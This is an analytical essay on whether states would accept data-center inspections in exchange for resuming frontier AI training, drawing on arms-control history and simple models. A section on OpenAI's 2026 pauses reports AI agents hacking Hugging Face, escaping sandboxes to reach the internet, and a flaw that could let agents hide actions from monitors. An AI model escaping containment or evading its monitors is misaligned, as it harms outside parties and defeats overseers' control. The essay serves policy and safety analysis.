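# Data-center inspections as a condition for resuming frontier AI training: would states accept them?

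## The exchange of inspection access for permission to train

One proposal would make data-center inspections a condition for resuming frontier AI training. Governments would first agree to stop the largest training runs. A government that wanted its companies to start again would then have to let outside inspectors into the data centers where the training happens, so that other governments could check that it stays within agreed limits. The idea comes from arms control, above all from the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), in force since 1997, and from the nuclear inspections of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). No states have made such an agreement for AI. Whether they could depends largely on whether governments and the companies that own the data centers would accept inspections.

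### What happens in a training run

In September 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI trained it in its largest run so far, using more than 100,000 GPUs (the chips that do most AI computation) at its Stargate site in Texas, as Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). This was a frontier training run, meaning one that uses about as much computation as the most capable models of the day, or more. The amount of computation that counts as frontier rises quickly. In 2024 Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 chips, less than a sixth as many as OpenAI used for Astra. An agreement to stop "frontier" runs therefore needs either a fixed threshold or a rule for updating one.

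The chips in Texas form a cluster, meaning a network connects them closely enough to work on one task. During training, each chip does part of the calculation and constantly exchanges results with the others, so all of them have to keep pace. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), an engineering study of training on 504 GPUs, describes runs in which hundreds of GPUs work in lockstep for weeks. This helps inspectors because a big run occupies a lot of tightly connected hardware for a long time.

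A training run produces a set of numbers, the model's weights, which are adjusted gradually to improve the model's answers. Anyone who copies the finished weights can run the model without having paid for the training, which is a large part of why companies and governments worry about letting outsiders into data centers. Training happens in stages. In pre-training, the model learns patterns from a large amount of data. In reinforcement learning (RL), it attempts tasks, receives scores, and shifts towards whatever scored well.

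The same chips can train a model one week and answer users' questions (called inference) the next. Inspectors therefore have to determine a cluster's workload, meaning the computation it is running at the time, as well as find and count its chips.

Inspectors could examine the logs that the cluster's software writes as it runs. Meta's Llama 3 run lasted 54 days and suffered 419 unexpected interruptions, about one every three hours, according to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026). Engineers could sort these by cause. Hardware failures accounted for 78%, with faulty GPUs and faulty memory the largest categories. Logs can also include measurements of the training itself. ByteRobust, a system for keeping large runs going, caught 5,948 silent faults in three months on 9,600 GPUs by monitoring for sudden jumps in the model's error and in the size of the corrections to its weights. An inspector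 who could read such records would learn a good deal about whether training took place, but also about how the company trains, which it would prefer to keep secret. Because the company's own software writes the logs, an inspector who suspects cheating would need other evidence to check them against.

### What each side gets

The exchange starts from a training halt, in which states agree to stop frontier training until specified conditions are met. A state that wants to resume declares a site and the workload it intends to run there. Inspectors check the declaration before the run begins and return while it continues. If the state turns them away, its permission lapses and the halt applies to it again.

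The state that resumes can train again, and the others get information, the lack of which is one of the main obstacles to a halt. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (Center for American Progress, 2026) quotes US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying on 8 September, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." The think tank points out that this could mean either that Chinese cooperation might change Washington's calculation or that Washington might not pause at all. Inspections could help only in the first case.

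It is easier to verify that a data center is shut down than that it is running only permitted work. An idle data center draws little power, while a busy one may be doing something allowed or something forbidden. David (in Somerville) (2026) concludes in *Recent work on AI workload verification* that a treaty signed today would probably mean switching data centers off and relying on inspectors and satellites, because the technical tools for checking workloads are not ready. Once they are, the data centers could be turned back on. He says he is no expert, but his reasoning holds up. It implies that a halt could begin years before anyone could offer terms for ending it.

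*AI Verification is needed for the US & China* (2026), by the hardware firm Amodo, gives examples of what inspectors would try to confirm: that a set of chips is doing only inference and no training, that the model running on them is a particular one that has passed agreed tests, or that a training run follows agreed code and data. The weights, the training data and customers' data would stay hidden throughout. Amodo builds equipment for this purpose, so it has an interest in what inspectors check. Its pilot system covers a single rack of chips, which is far smaller than the site in Texas.

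### Who would inspect, and when

Inspectors could come from a rival state or an international agency. American and Soviet teams inspected each other's missile sites from 1988. A rival's inspectors have a strong motive to look hard, and their own government will believe them, but they also have a strong motive to steal secrets. International agencies are the more familiar arrangement. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons carries out inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention, and the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects civil nuclear sites. Agency staff answer to all the member states together, which reduces the risk of theft but doesn't remove it, because each inspector is still a citizen of a particular country.

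Each country could instead inspect its own data centers through a domestic authority and share the findings. Companies would presumably find this easiest to accept. But each side would have to believe a report by its rival's officials about its rival's companies, and neither the United States nor China currently has an authority that could write a very convincing one. According to *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco* (2026), in the Slovenian newspaper Delo, the US Commerce Department's center for testing AI has an annual budget of only $15 million, against almost $90 million for its British counterpart. In China, several ministries and agencies split the oversight. Many of the strongest technical experts there work at private research institutes, which have no power to demand access to a company's best models, let alone its internal logs.

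A routine inspection is a scheduled or randomly selected visit to a site that the state has declared. It can show whether the Texas cluster is running what the United States said it would run, but it can't reveal a second cluster that the United States never declared. The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) covers undeclared sites through challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to any site, declared or not, at the request of another state that suspects a violation. Governments find these much harder to accept, because the suspected site may be a military base or belong to a company that has nothing to do with AI. A purely domestic authority is also poorly suited to conduct them, since the accused state would be investigating itself.

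### Signatures, laws and open doors

News reports about AI agreements tend to conflate three events: a government signs an agreement, a legislature gives inspectors the right to enter private property, and a company lets inspectors in, hands over the logs and allows its engineers to answer questions. These events can happen years apart, out of order, or not at all. Signing obligates a government to other governments, but the data centers mostly belong to companies, which did not sign. A law can compel a company to admit inspectors, but the company can still be slow and unhelpful. A company may also invite outsiders in without a treaty or law requiring it.

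As of December 2026, no agreement between states halts frontier AI training, and no government has publicly agreed to let foreign inspectors into its AI data centers. The exchange of inspection access for permission to train exists only in proposals, such as the draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley.

Governments have signed several AI declarations that do not oblige them to admit inspectors. In September, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body, as Stanciuc reported in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026). In November, several governments, including Canada and Japan, joined OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies in a non-binding, French-led declaration on sharing information and giving early warning of serious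 incidents. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor in Ottawa, told Global News in *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?* (2026) that he had nothing against the declaration's content but that it would fail without regulators to follow it up. The same month, the United States and nine partners signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains, which concerns theft, smuggling and infrastructure. Washington and Beijing have a dialogue on AI, but VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reports that their planned channel for reporting incidents to each other was still not operating in mid-November. President Trump met President Xi in Shenzhen a few days later, and The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* (2026) reports that the meeting ended without a major breakthrough.

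Delo notes that no US federal law requires AI companies even to tell the government about safety incidents, and that bills to change this have stalled in Congress. The November 2026 elections may improve their chances. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* (2026), thinks an AI bill could probably get the 60 Senate votes needed to overcome a filibuster. But overriding a presidential veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House, and the Democrats will hold 56 and at least 250. They would need 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives. A veto is a real possibility because Trump was still maintaining in early December that nobody can put the brakes on AI development, as iDNES.cz reported in *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026). Illinois has gone further than Congress, with a law that requires independent audits of frontier models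 from January 2028. But those auditors will be private third parties, and a law admitting officials of a foreign government would have to go much further.

Some AI companies have accepted limited outside scrutiny without being legally required to. American companies have promised to hire outside auditors under a voluntary White House accord, and OpenAI and Anthropic have pledged to take in embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with continuing, employee-level access. In China, where the government has more direct power over companies, officials have visited AI laboratories to discuss limits on releasing the most advanced models. In each case, the auditors, evaluators or officials act on behalf of the host company or its own government.

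### OpenAI's pauses and restarts in 2026

Meanwhile, companies have begun to stop and restart training under conditions they set themselves. The clearest case is OpenAI, which did so twice between July and October.

In July, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking skill compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI first stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet, then reviewed the workloads one at a time to decide which could safely resume. It also suspended RL training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and held back its largest planned RL run for longer.

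OpenAI set out its new requirements on 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Workloads that run model-written code now need a stronger sandbox, a sealed environment that limits what the code can access. Network controls should prevent any single compromised component from opening a route to the internet by itself. Automated monitors check each fragment of text as the model generates it. When they flag a likely breach of a critical boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computation required for the inference it covers. The company took on this substantial burden without any treaty, which suggests that the expense of checking need not prevent an inspection agreement.

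OpenAI restarted the large RL run on 28 August. The company wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the new requirements were in place by then, although it was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

About three weeks later, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. KQED noted in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026) that OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for the second time in three months. Kahn (2026) judged in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the security upgrades made after the Hugging Face attack had been insufficient. During this pause, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (2026) that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier RL run. The model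 is the safety case already used in the aviation and nuclear industries, a reasoned argument from evidence that a system is safe enough to operate. OpenAI described this as a goal and conceded that AI companies can't yet match the rigor of those industries.

The September pause lasted 11 days. To test its repairs, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their own environments. Some escaped sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet, according to a company statement carried in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* (2026). OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed RL training and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October. It announced this on 23 October.

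The procedure resembles the exchange between states in that permission to continue depends on evidence that conditions have been met. But OpenAI set the conditions, gathered the evidence and gave itself permission. The first time, it concluded that the conditions had been met, and was proved wrong within a month. An outside inspector might have missed the same configuration error, but a foreign government that had stopped its own companies' training would hardly accept OpenAI's word as grounds for the restart, and it would have waited three weeks to hear of it.

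METR and Redwood Research, two organizations that evaluate AI safety, reported on 22 October that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. One of these could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the patches (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026). An inspection agreement would require someone to verify such patches.

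OpenAI's pauses also differed in scope from a training halt. They applied to reinforcement learning and to the company's internal use of finished models, because agents had escaped during those activities. An agreement that limited only the computation spent on training would not cover internal use, so negotiators who share OpenAI's worry would have to add a separate provision for it.

The September pause is over, and nothing as broad has followed it. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. A week later, *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (Exame, 2026) relayed an Axios report that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic were debating whether to keep future models inside the labs or stop training more advanced ones. Anthropic had postponed a stage of pre-training to strengthen security. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had called for a limit on the most powerful systems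 until there are reliable ways to control them, but neither company had committed to stopping.

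## When a state gains from admitting inspectors

A government that receives an offer to resume training under inspection has to compare the offer with what it could get by refusing. If the offer is better, the government then has to decide whether the difference makes up for the harm that inspectors might do. It should accept if

*V* − *A* ≥ *pL* + *C*

*V*, the value of permitted resumption, is everything the state gains from training within the agreed limits under inspection. Most of it comes from better models. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, add that verification lets a compliant state show openly that it is complying, which gives rivals less reason to race if they believe it. *A* is the value of the state's best alternative to admitting inspectors, which might be to sit out the halt, train in secret, or leave the agreement and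 train openly.

On the other side, *p* is the probability that the inspections cause a damaging leak, and *L* is the loss if they do. The leak might involve a model's weights, a training method or military work on the same site. Secrets that a rival's hackers would have stolen anyway don't count. *C* is the political harm to the government from admitting foreign inspectors, even if nothing leaks. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), which proposes trial inspections of data centers, lists some likely sources of trouble: general antagonism between the United States and China, Chinese objections to American chip export controls, and Western fears of Chinese espionage. The first two mostly raise *C*, while the third is about *p* and *L*.

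The figures in this example are invented and in arbitrary units. Permitted resumption is worth 100 to a state and a continued halt is worth 60, so the state gains 40, before losses, by accepting inspectors. The leak probability is 0.1, the loss from a leak is 200 and the political damage is 10, so the expected loss is 0.1 × 200 + 10 = 30. The state accepts because the gain is larger than the expected loss, which would remain true until the leak probability reached 0.15.

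If the state could also resume training without permission, and doing so were worth 90, the gain from accepting would fall to 10. The cost would still be 30, so the state would refuse. Better protection of secrets would hardly help, because even with no risk of a leak, the gain would only equal the political cost of 10. The condition therefore works only if refusing actually keeps a state from training. With these figures, the state would accept only if its best alternative were worth no more than 70.

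### Whether refusal stops the training

Other governments can make unpermitted training less attractive by detecting it and responding. Suppose, again with invented figures, that such training is worth 90 to a state if nobody responds and 40 if the others impose sanctions or restart their own runs. Its expected value then falls to 70 or less only if the state thinks a response is at least 40% likely.

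The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank skeptical of arms control, argues that Washington is usually reluctant to call out violations because it wants to protect the arms control process, and that it keeps observing agreements long after its opponents have stopped. If Beijing shares this view, it may refuse inspections that it would have accepted under a firmer halt. The institute's generalization is sweeping, though, and AI may be an easier case than most. A government could respond to a violation by letting its own companies train again. The threat is credible because many of those companies would welcome the chance, but carrying it out would end the halt for everyone.

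*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a similar choice as a small game in which a leading country and a following country each decide whether to pause or advance. Without an agreement, both advance. Each country will give up no more for verification than it gains by cooperating instead of racing. *A* in this game is therefore the value of a race, because no halt is already in place if the countries fail to agree. The game also omits punishment after a country breaks out, which an actual halt would rely on.

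It does assign a separate value to waiting while the rival advances, which is the position of a state that refused inspectors, honored the halt and watched its rival train with permission. If a halt is worth 60 when everyone observes it, it might be worth only 30 to that state, and the gain from accepting would rise from 40 to 70. The first acceptance could thus make the second much easier to obtain. An essay in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, describes how bad waiting might look, since the winner of an AI race could achieve unassailable military dominance and coming second could mean annihilation in a war. The essay argues against racing, but a government that believed its description might also train in secret, so the other states would still need a good chance of catching it.

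### How much an inspector can safely see

Inspectors need enough access to persuade anyone to lift a halt, but more access also makes leaks more likely. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, consider this tradeoff the main obstacle to arms control in general.

Their model has one state that could arm and a rival that watches it. In each period the rival makes a peaceful offer or takes some costly action, such as an attack, sanctions or an arms build-up of its own. The first state chooses whether to open itself to monitoring and whether to invest secretly in arms. Under a deal it doesn't invest, and the rival rewards it with better offers. Both save the cost of arming and conflict, so there is a surplus to share. The deal deters secret cheating if

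*δ*[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)]*S* ≥ *δλ*(*W* − *P*) − *k*

The surplus *S* is the most that a cheating state can lose. The state loses it if its effort succeeds, which happens with probability *λ* and becomes known at once, or if monitoring catches the effort before it succeeds, which happens with probability *τ*. On the right, *W* is what the state can expect once it has the new arms, *P* is what it gets under punishment, and *k* is the cost of the attempt. The factor *δ* discounts the next period. A stronger temptation to cheat requires a higher *τ*.

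Sometimes a rival can reach the necessary *τ* with its own spies and satellites. Coe and Vaynman call the result a closed deal, since nobody has to admit inspectors. Otherwise the state has to open up, and the rival may learn things that would help it in a war or an arms race. If it learns enough, it will do better by exploiting the knowledge than by keeping the deal. An open deal is therefore possible only if the minimum openness that reassures the rival doesn't exceed the maximum that is safe for the inspected state.

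The model also implies that if monitoring exposed nothing except cheating, some deal would always be possible, however strong the temptation to cheat. With perfect detection, the rival would see any cheating immediately and could respond just as it would have without a deal. This is less convincing for AI, because a country whose companies have stopped frontier training for a year may not be able to respond as quickly as one that never stopped. Coe and Vaynman show in an online appendix that their main results hold when both sides can arm, which is closer to the position of the United States and China.

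A complete shutdown would be something like a closed deal, because satellites might be able to confirm it. Permission to resume would need an open deal, because outside monitoring reveals little about what a data center is running, as Harack and colleagues point out. States could therefore agree to stop and then fail to agree on how to start again, even if nobody had cheated.

Coe and Vaynman test the model on three periods. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships without inspections, because a battleship took years to build and spies could easily track the work. They failed to limit armies and air forces. Inspections could have worked, as Allied supervision of Germany had shown, but Britain didn't want them. Its stocks of war material had run dangerously low, and a First Lord of the Admiralty worried about revealing the "bareness of the cupboard." Inspections can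 therefore also hurt a state by exposing its weakness. A state with fewer working AI chips than its rivals think might refuse inspectors for the same reason.

In Iraq, Saddam Hussein's government had suspended its programs for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The office that had hidden the weapons also guarded Saddam, and inspectors wanted to search palaces where he lived. He had good reason to fear this, because the United States was helping his domestic opponents try to overthrow him and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Senior American officials took his refusals as evidence of hidden weapons. Coe and Vaynman conclude that without the danger to Saddam, Iraq would have had no reason to refuse and the 2003 war would not have happened. That conclusion is too strong, because they also report that Saddam planned to restart the programs once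 sanctions ended, which would have made permanent inspectors unwelcome anyway. Still, a state that keeps inspectors out of a cluster may be protecting intelligence work rather than forbidden training, and a rival could easily misread its refusal as American officials misread Saddam's.

The most encouraging case is from the Cold War. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspecting Soviet missile facilities anywhere at any time, and later concluded that it couldn't accept the same terms itself. The negotiators then narrowed the access. The American plan for monitoring a production facility used a sensor that would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the details of permitted ones. This made the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles possible. The Soviet leadership had also decided that its generals opposed inspections mainly to hide waste and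 incompetence, so its estimate of *L* fell without any change in what the inspectors would see.

The arms races in these three periods account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries, but that doesn't tell us what share of failed negotiations the trade-off explains. The evidence is also thinner on the Soviet side than on the American and British sides. Coe and Vaynman also make a claim that matters for *C*: domestic opponents make arms control difficult only because safe inspections usually reveal too little to satisfy them. If so, better protection of secrets would allow more revealing inspections, reducing both the political cost and the leak risk. I expect some of the hostility to remain, particularly towards Chinese inspectors in Texas or American ones in China.

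### Where data centers fall among dual-use technologies

Some technologies make this trade-off much worse than others. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) sorts them by two properties. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use. It depends on the technology's size and appearance, whether the two uses share a development path, where and how states deploy it, and how fast they can convert it from one use to the other. Integration is how widely a technology is used across the armed forces and the civilian economy. An inspector of a widely used technology is likely to learn about many things the agreement doesn't cover.

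| | Few, isolated uses | Many, widespread uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | Best prospects. Long-range missiles after 1970: agreements with various kinds of verification | Modest prospects. Warships and aircraft: agreements that rely on intelligence or restricted inspections |
| **Hard to distinguish** | Modest prospects. Nuclear technology: an agreement with intrusive inspections | "Dead zone." Cyber weapons, recent drones, satellites after 1970: no agreements |

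Vaynman and Volpe examined 24 technologies, some of which changed position over time, and counted five cases in the dead zone. Only one of these, biological technology, led to a treaty, which has no verification protocol. Anti-satellite weapons show why negotiations fail. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it, so in 1978 the Soviets wanted the American Space Shuttle included in the ban. Inspections might have settled such disputes, but the Reagan administration told Congress in 1984 that inspections could expose American military and civilian secrets.

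Civilian and military uses of nuclear technology are also hard to tell apart, because the same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb. But nuclear plants are fairly isolated from the rest of the economy and the armed forces. In 1967 West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal nuclear industrial secrets. They raised no wider military danger, and they saw an advantage in showing Moscow that West Germany wasn't building a bomb.

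The pattern is suggestive, but the authors sorted the technologies themselves, already knowing the outcomes. One of the five dead-zone cases, motor vehicles, adds little evidence because they list no failed negotiation for it.

Vaynman and Volpe put AI in the dead zone and expect efforts to control it to fail. Military and civilian systems look alike unless inspectors can examine their inner workings, and AI is becoming part of so many other products and weapons that states will resist letting inspectors look. But their argument is about military AI. An agreement on frontier training would limit large runs whatever their purpose, so inspectors would have to distinguish permitted from forbidden workloads but wouldn't need to tell military models from civilian ones.

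A data center is easy to find. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates counting chips by their unique identifiers as highly feasible within a year, and joint monitoring of everything that passes through a site's entrances as highly feasible within two. The workload is harder to verify, because a switch from inference to training changes nothing visible from outside. A site's size may also become a weaker clue to whether it is being used for frontier training. Harack and colleagues deliberately assume that developers will be able to spread a training run over many smaller sites with little loss of efficiency, in which case inspectors would have to cover those sites as well.

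Some data centers host more unrelated work than others. A data center that serves businesses, hospitals and an intelligence agency would expose all of them to an inspector who went beyond the agreed limits. One built only for training holds fewer unrelated secrets, and Harack and colleagues list keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites as a best practice. A government can therefore choose, to some extent, how much an inspection would put at risk.

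The mixed site belongs in the dead zone, at least for now. A dedicated training site could move close to nuclear plants in the table once inspectors can check workloads reliably, but nobody has yet proved the technology for doing so. Harack and colleagues judge that states can't verify rules on data-center computing today but could after five years of serious effort, whereas rules on AI-enabled weapons would remain only partly verifiable. Baker (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, also says that states need significant progress on several research problems before they can check rules on data-center computing confidently.

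In 1964 the superpowers failed to agree on a missile freeze, partly because the Soviet space program used the same boosters and launch sites as the missile force. By the early 1970s the missiles were in hardened silos and the space rockets looked visibly different, and the two sides reached an agreement without inspections. Two studies that Vaynman co-wrote explain this success differently. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites, while Vaynman and Volpe say the rockets themselves had become easier to tell apart. Both changes happened at about the same time, so the history can't show which explanation is right. For AI, the first explanation is a reason to invest in monitoring. The second is a reason to build training sites that look and operate differently from ordinary data centers, which governments could begin to require before the monitoring tools are ready.

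Vaynman and Volpe suggest another approach, limiting what states do with AI but not the technology itself. Other states would watch for harmful effects and respond to them. They admit that the response would come after the damage. This makes the approach a poor substitute for inspections if the fear is that a model might escape or cause harm during training.

### When the rival gains more

Even an inspection that leaked nothing might not be acceptable. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, argues that before asking how to make an agreement enforceable, one has to ask why adversaries would negotiate at all. A state may refuse a deal that benefits it because its rival would benefit more. Political scientists call this a concern with relative gains. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) expresses it as

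*U*ᵢ = *m*ᵢ − *ψm*ⱼ

where *U*ᵢ is a country's security, *m*ᵢ its own AI capability and *m*ⱼ its rival's. The coefficient *ψ* measures how much the rival's capability hurts. Whenever *ψ* is above zero, a country that pauses alone becomes less secure while its rival continues.

The same reasoning can reverse the result of the first example, in which the state had a net gain of 10. Suppose the rival has a net gain of 30 and *ψ* is 0.5. The deal is now worth 10 − 0.5 × 30 = −5 to the state, so it refuses. These figures are also invented, but they show that the objection depends on the strength of the rivalry, since the state would accept if *ψ* were below one third.

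The rival could also compensate the reluctant state. If it gave up 10 of its gain, perhaps by easing a trade restriction, each side would be 20 ahead and the deal would be worth 20 − 0.5 × 20 = 10 to the reluctant state. Relative gains therefore prevent an agreement only when the two sides can't find a suitable concession or don't trust each other to deliver it. They can also be a reason to sign. Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, lists disarmament, stability, and advantage as main purposes of arms control, and finds that the Nixon administration combined them in negotiating the 1972 treaty on missile defenses. Two governments can both sign for advantage if each expects to benefit more than the other.

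The Carnegie Endowment (2026) argues that the United States and China would both benefit from cooperation. The United States may lead in AI safety tests and safeguards, but Chinese researchers have been inventive with far less computing power, and China has more experience regulating AI in detail. This is a good answer to Americans who fear giving away safety research, but it does little to address the fear that China would use a permitted training run to catch up.

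A stronger reply is that both countries may have more to fear from uncontrolled AI than from each other. The formula above omits disasters that harm both. The Center for American Progress sees such a danger in models that have already escaped containment and hacked outsiders, and argues that the United States and China should help each other gain time. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) adds this danger to a simple model of a two-sided race. In that model, the more an agreement reduces the probability of catastrophe, the more security a state loses by abandoning it. The paper also warns that an agreement based only on verification may look unstable at first, because participants could suddenly resume the race.

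In the acceptance condition, the danger of racing lowers its value. The state in the earlier example refused inspectors because resuming without permission was worth 90. If it comes to believe that an uninspected race adds four percentage points to the chance of a disaster with a loss of 500, it should subtract 20, leaving the race worth 70. The gain from accepting inspectors then rises to 30, which just offsets what the state loses by admitting them. The example assumes that training under inspection doesn't carry the added risk. Inspectors who only count chips and computation might do little to reduce that risk, so the limits they enforce would have to make training safer as well as smaller.

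However, a more fearful government isn't always more willing to accept inspectors in exchange for resuming training. If the halt is holding, the danger may be lowest while nobody trains, and a sufficiently frightened government would rather keep the halt.

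## What inspectors would need to see in a data center

A government that finds the trade worthwhile still has to settle what inspectors may look at, which depends on how a state might cheat. Suppose the United States declares that its cluster in Texas will be used only to answer users' questions. China would want to know whether that is true and whether the United States also has an undeclared cluster.

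Baker breaks the job of checking large-scale AI work into four subgoals. Applied to Texas, inspectors would have to establish that:

- The declared work really happened. The United States might claim to be running an old model while training a new one.
- The declared work is allowed. An honest declaration can still describe a forbidden run, such as one that uses banned biological data.
- The cluster did nothing else of any size.
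- The United States has no other large cluster, either in a building of its own or in a closed-off part of a known data center.

A state that wanted to cheat would pick the method least likely to be detected, so the system is only about as good as its weakest check. If inspectors had a 90% chance of spotting a false declaration but only a 20% chance of finding a hidden cluster (invented figures), the state would hide a cluster, and giving inspectors more access in Texas would not help. Baker admits that this rule of thumb does not cover a state that cheats a little in several ways at once.

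### The ladder of access

The table lists seven kinds of access, from least to most intrusive. Inspectors would normally combine several of them.

| Access | What it can check | What it can't check | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watching power and cooling from outside | Whether a large site is running or shut down | What the site is computing | Little that satellites don't already show |
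| Counting chips and reading serial numbers | Whether the declared hardware is there | What the chips do, or whether there are more elsewhere | Total computing power, suppliers, shortages |
| Cameras and seals | Whether chips come or go between visits | The workload | Deliveries, repairs, staff movements |
| Cabling and network layout | Whether the chips could work together on a large training run | What they actually run | The cluster's design |
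| Job and power logs | Whether declared work accounts for the chips' time | Whether the job logs are honest, unless other evidence supports them | The size, timing and failures of a company's experiments |
| Re-running samples of declared work | Whether the work happened as described | Work the company left out | Pieces of code, data and weights, at least to the machines doing the check |
| Examining code, data and weights | Whether the declared work obeys the rules | Undeclared work and hidden clusters | The company's most valuable secrets |

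Large clusters can be detected from outside because they use so much electricity. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from MIRI, measures clusters in H100-equivalents, after a widely used Nvidia chip. One H100 draws 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need 70 megawatts before any cooling. Power lines for that load are visible even in public satellite images. Some factories draw as much, so the commentary on the draft suggests visiting every aluminum smelter to check that none has been converted into a secret data center.

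Counting chips is simple, but a state could report 5,000 working chips as broken and secretly install them elsewhere. The MIRI draft therefore counts every discarded chip as working until officials have overseen and certified its destruction. Governments may find a chip count easier to accept than the later levels of inspection. Baker considers information about who owns chips less sensitive than information about how they are used, and points out that Washington and Moscow told each other where their nuclear bases were.

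Cameras and seals give inspectors an unbroken record of what happened between visits, known as continuity of knowledge. The IAEA has more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals at nuclear sites, so this kind of monitoring is routine.

Checking the cabling is the first level of inspection that reveals anything about the workload. Chips that train a model together have to exchange far more data than chips that answer questions. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes to exploit this by dividing a cluster into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. The slow connections could carry the text of questions and answers but not the corrections to the weights that chips share during training. Inspectors would check the cables without reading any code. For a site that declares only inference, this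 is probably the best trade-off between what inspectors learn and what the site must reveal. It would not help at a site permitted to train, which needs the fast connections, and it could fail even at an inference site if researchers find ways to train models over slow ones.

Inspectors at a training site would have to account for how the chips' time was used. The job log records which program ran on which chips and for how long. The declared jobs would have to fill enough of the available hours to leave too few for a forbidden run. In a cluster of 100,000 chips, even a 5% error leaves the output of 5,000 chips unexplained, and Baker counts thousands of chips running for several months as large-scale use.

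Inspectors can use power sensors to check the logs, since a company could invent a job to cover for a secret one. Baker lists three warning signs: the declared job seems to take longer than it should, the chips use more electricity than the job needs, or the detailed pattern of power use doesn't match. Inspectors also need a good estimate of how efficiently the job could have run, because otherwise the company can blame the extra time or electricity on bad engineering. Network taps, which sample the traffic between chips, would give stronger evidence, but the best versions require redesigned hardware.

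Re-running parts of the training is a more direct test. During training, the company saves snapshots of the weights, along with the code and data it used between one snapshot and the next. The inspectors choose some of these segments at random, repeat the calculation on chips they trust, and check whether the results roughly match. They don't need to repeat much of the training. If a company has faked 5% of the segments and every fake fails the test, 60 random samples will catch at least one about 95% of the time.

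However, a company might construct segments that reproduce correctly even though it never did the training they appear to record, so inspectors would need further tests to detect this. They would also need somewhere to run their checks. Baker describes a small "trusted cluster" for which the inspecting side supplies and guards the chips, while the inspected side controls the room around them and what leaves it.

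How intrusive inspections must be depends on what the agreement forbids. To verify a ban on all training at a site, inspectors might only need to check the cabling and count the chips. To verify a limit on the computation in each training run, they must also check logs and re-run computations. If permission depends on how a company trains its model or what the model can do, a person or an automated system must examine the code, data or weights. Negotiators who want less intrusive inspections should therefore prefer limits on computation, although these are a less precise way to identify dangerous training.

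### Searching for undeclared clusters

The MIRI draft would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ operations, the individual calculations chips perform. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about three times that many. The draft's figures show how long a hidden cluster would take to reach this limit and how hard the cluster would be to find.

| Hidden cluster (H100-equivalents) | Time to reach the limit | Chance of finding it |
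|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Under 3 hours | Easy to find |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Probably easy |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Unclear |
| 100 | 4 months | Becoming quite difficult |
| 16 | 2 years | Challenging |

A cluster of around 1,000 chips is the worrying case, because it could break the limit in less than two weeks and might escape notice. With a limit a hundred times higher, the same cluster would need more than three years, and a state that wanted to finish sooner would have to hide closer to 10,000 chips. An agreement that limits only the largest runs is therefore much easier to police than the MIRI draft. That advantage would shrink as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability has been falling by two-thirds every year because of better algorithms. Four more years at that rate would almost cancel out the hundredfold difference.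 To prevent this, the draft would ban the research that produces better algorithms, which is a far bigger demand than letting in inspectors.

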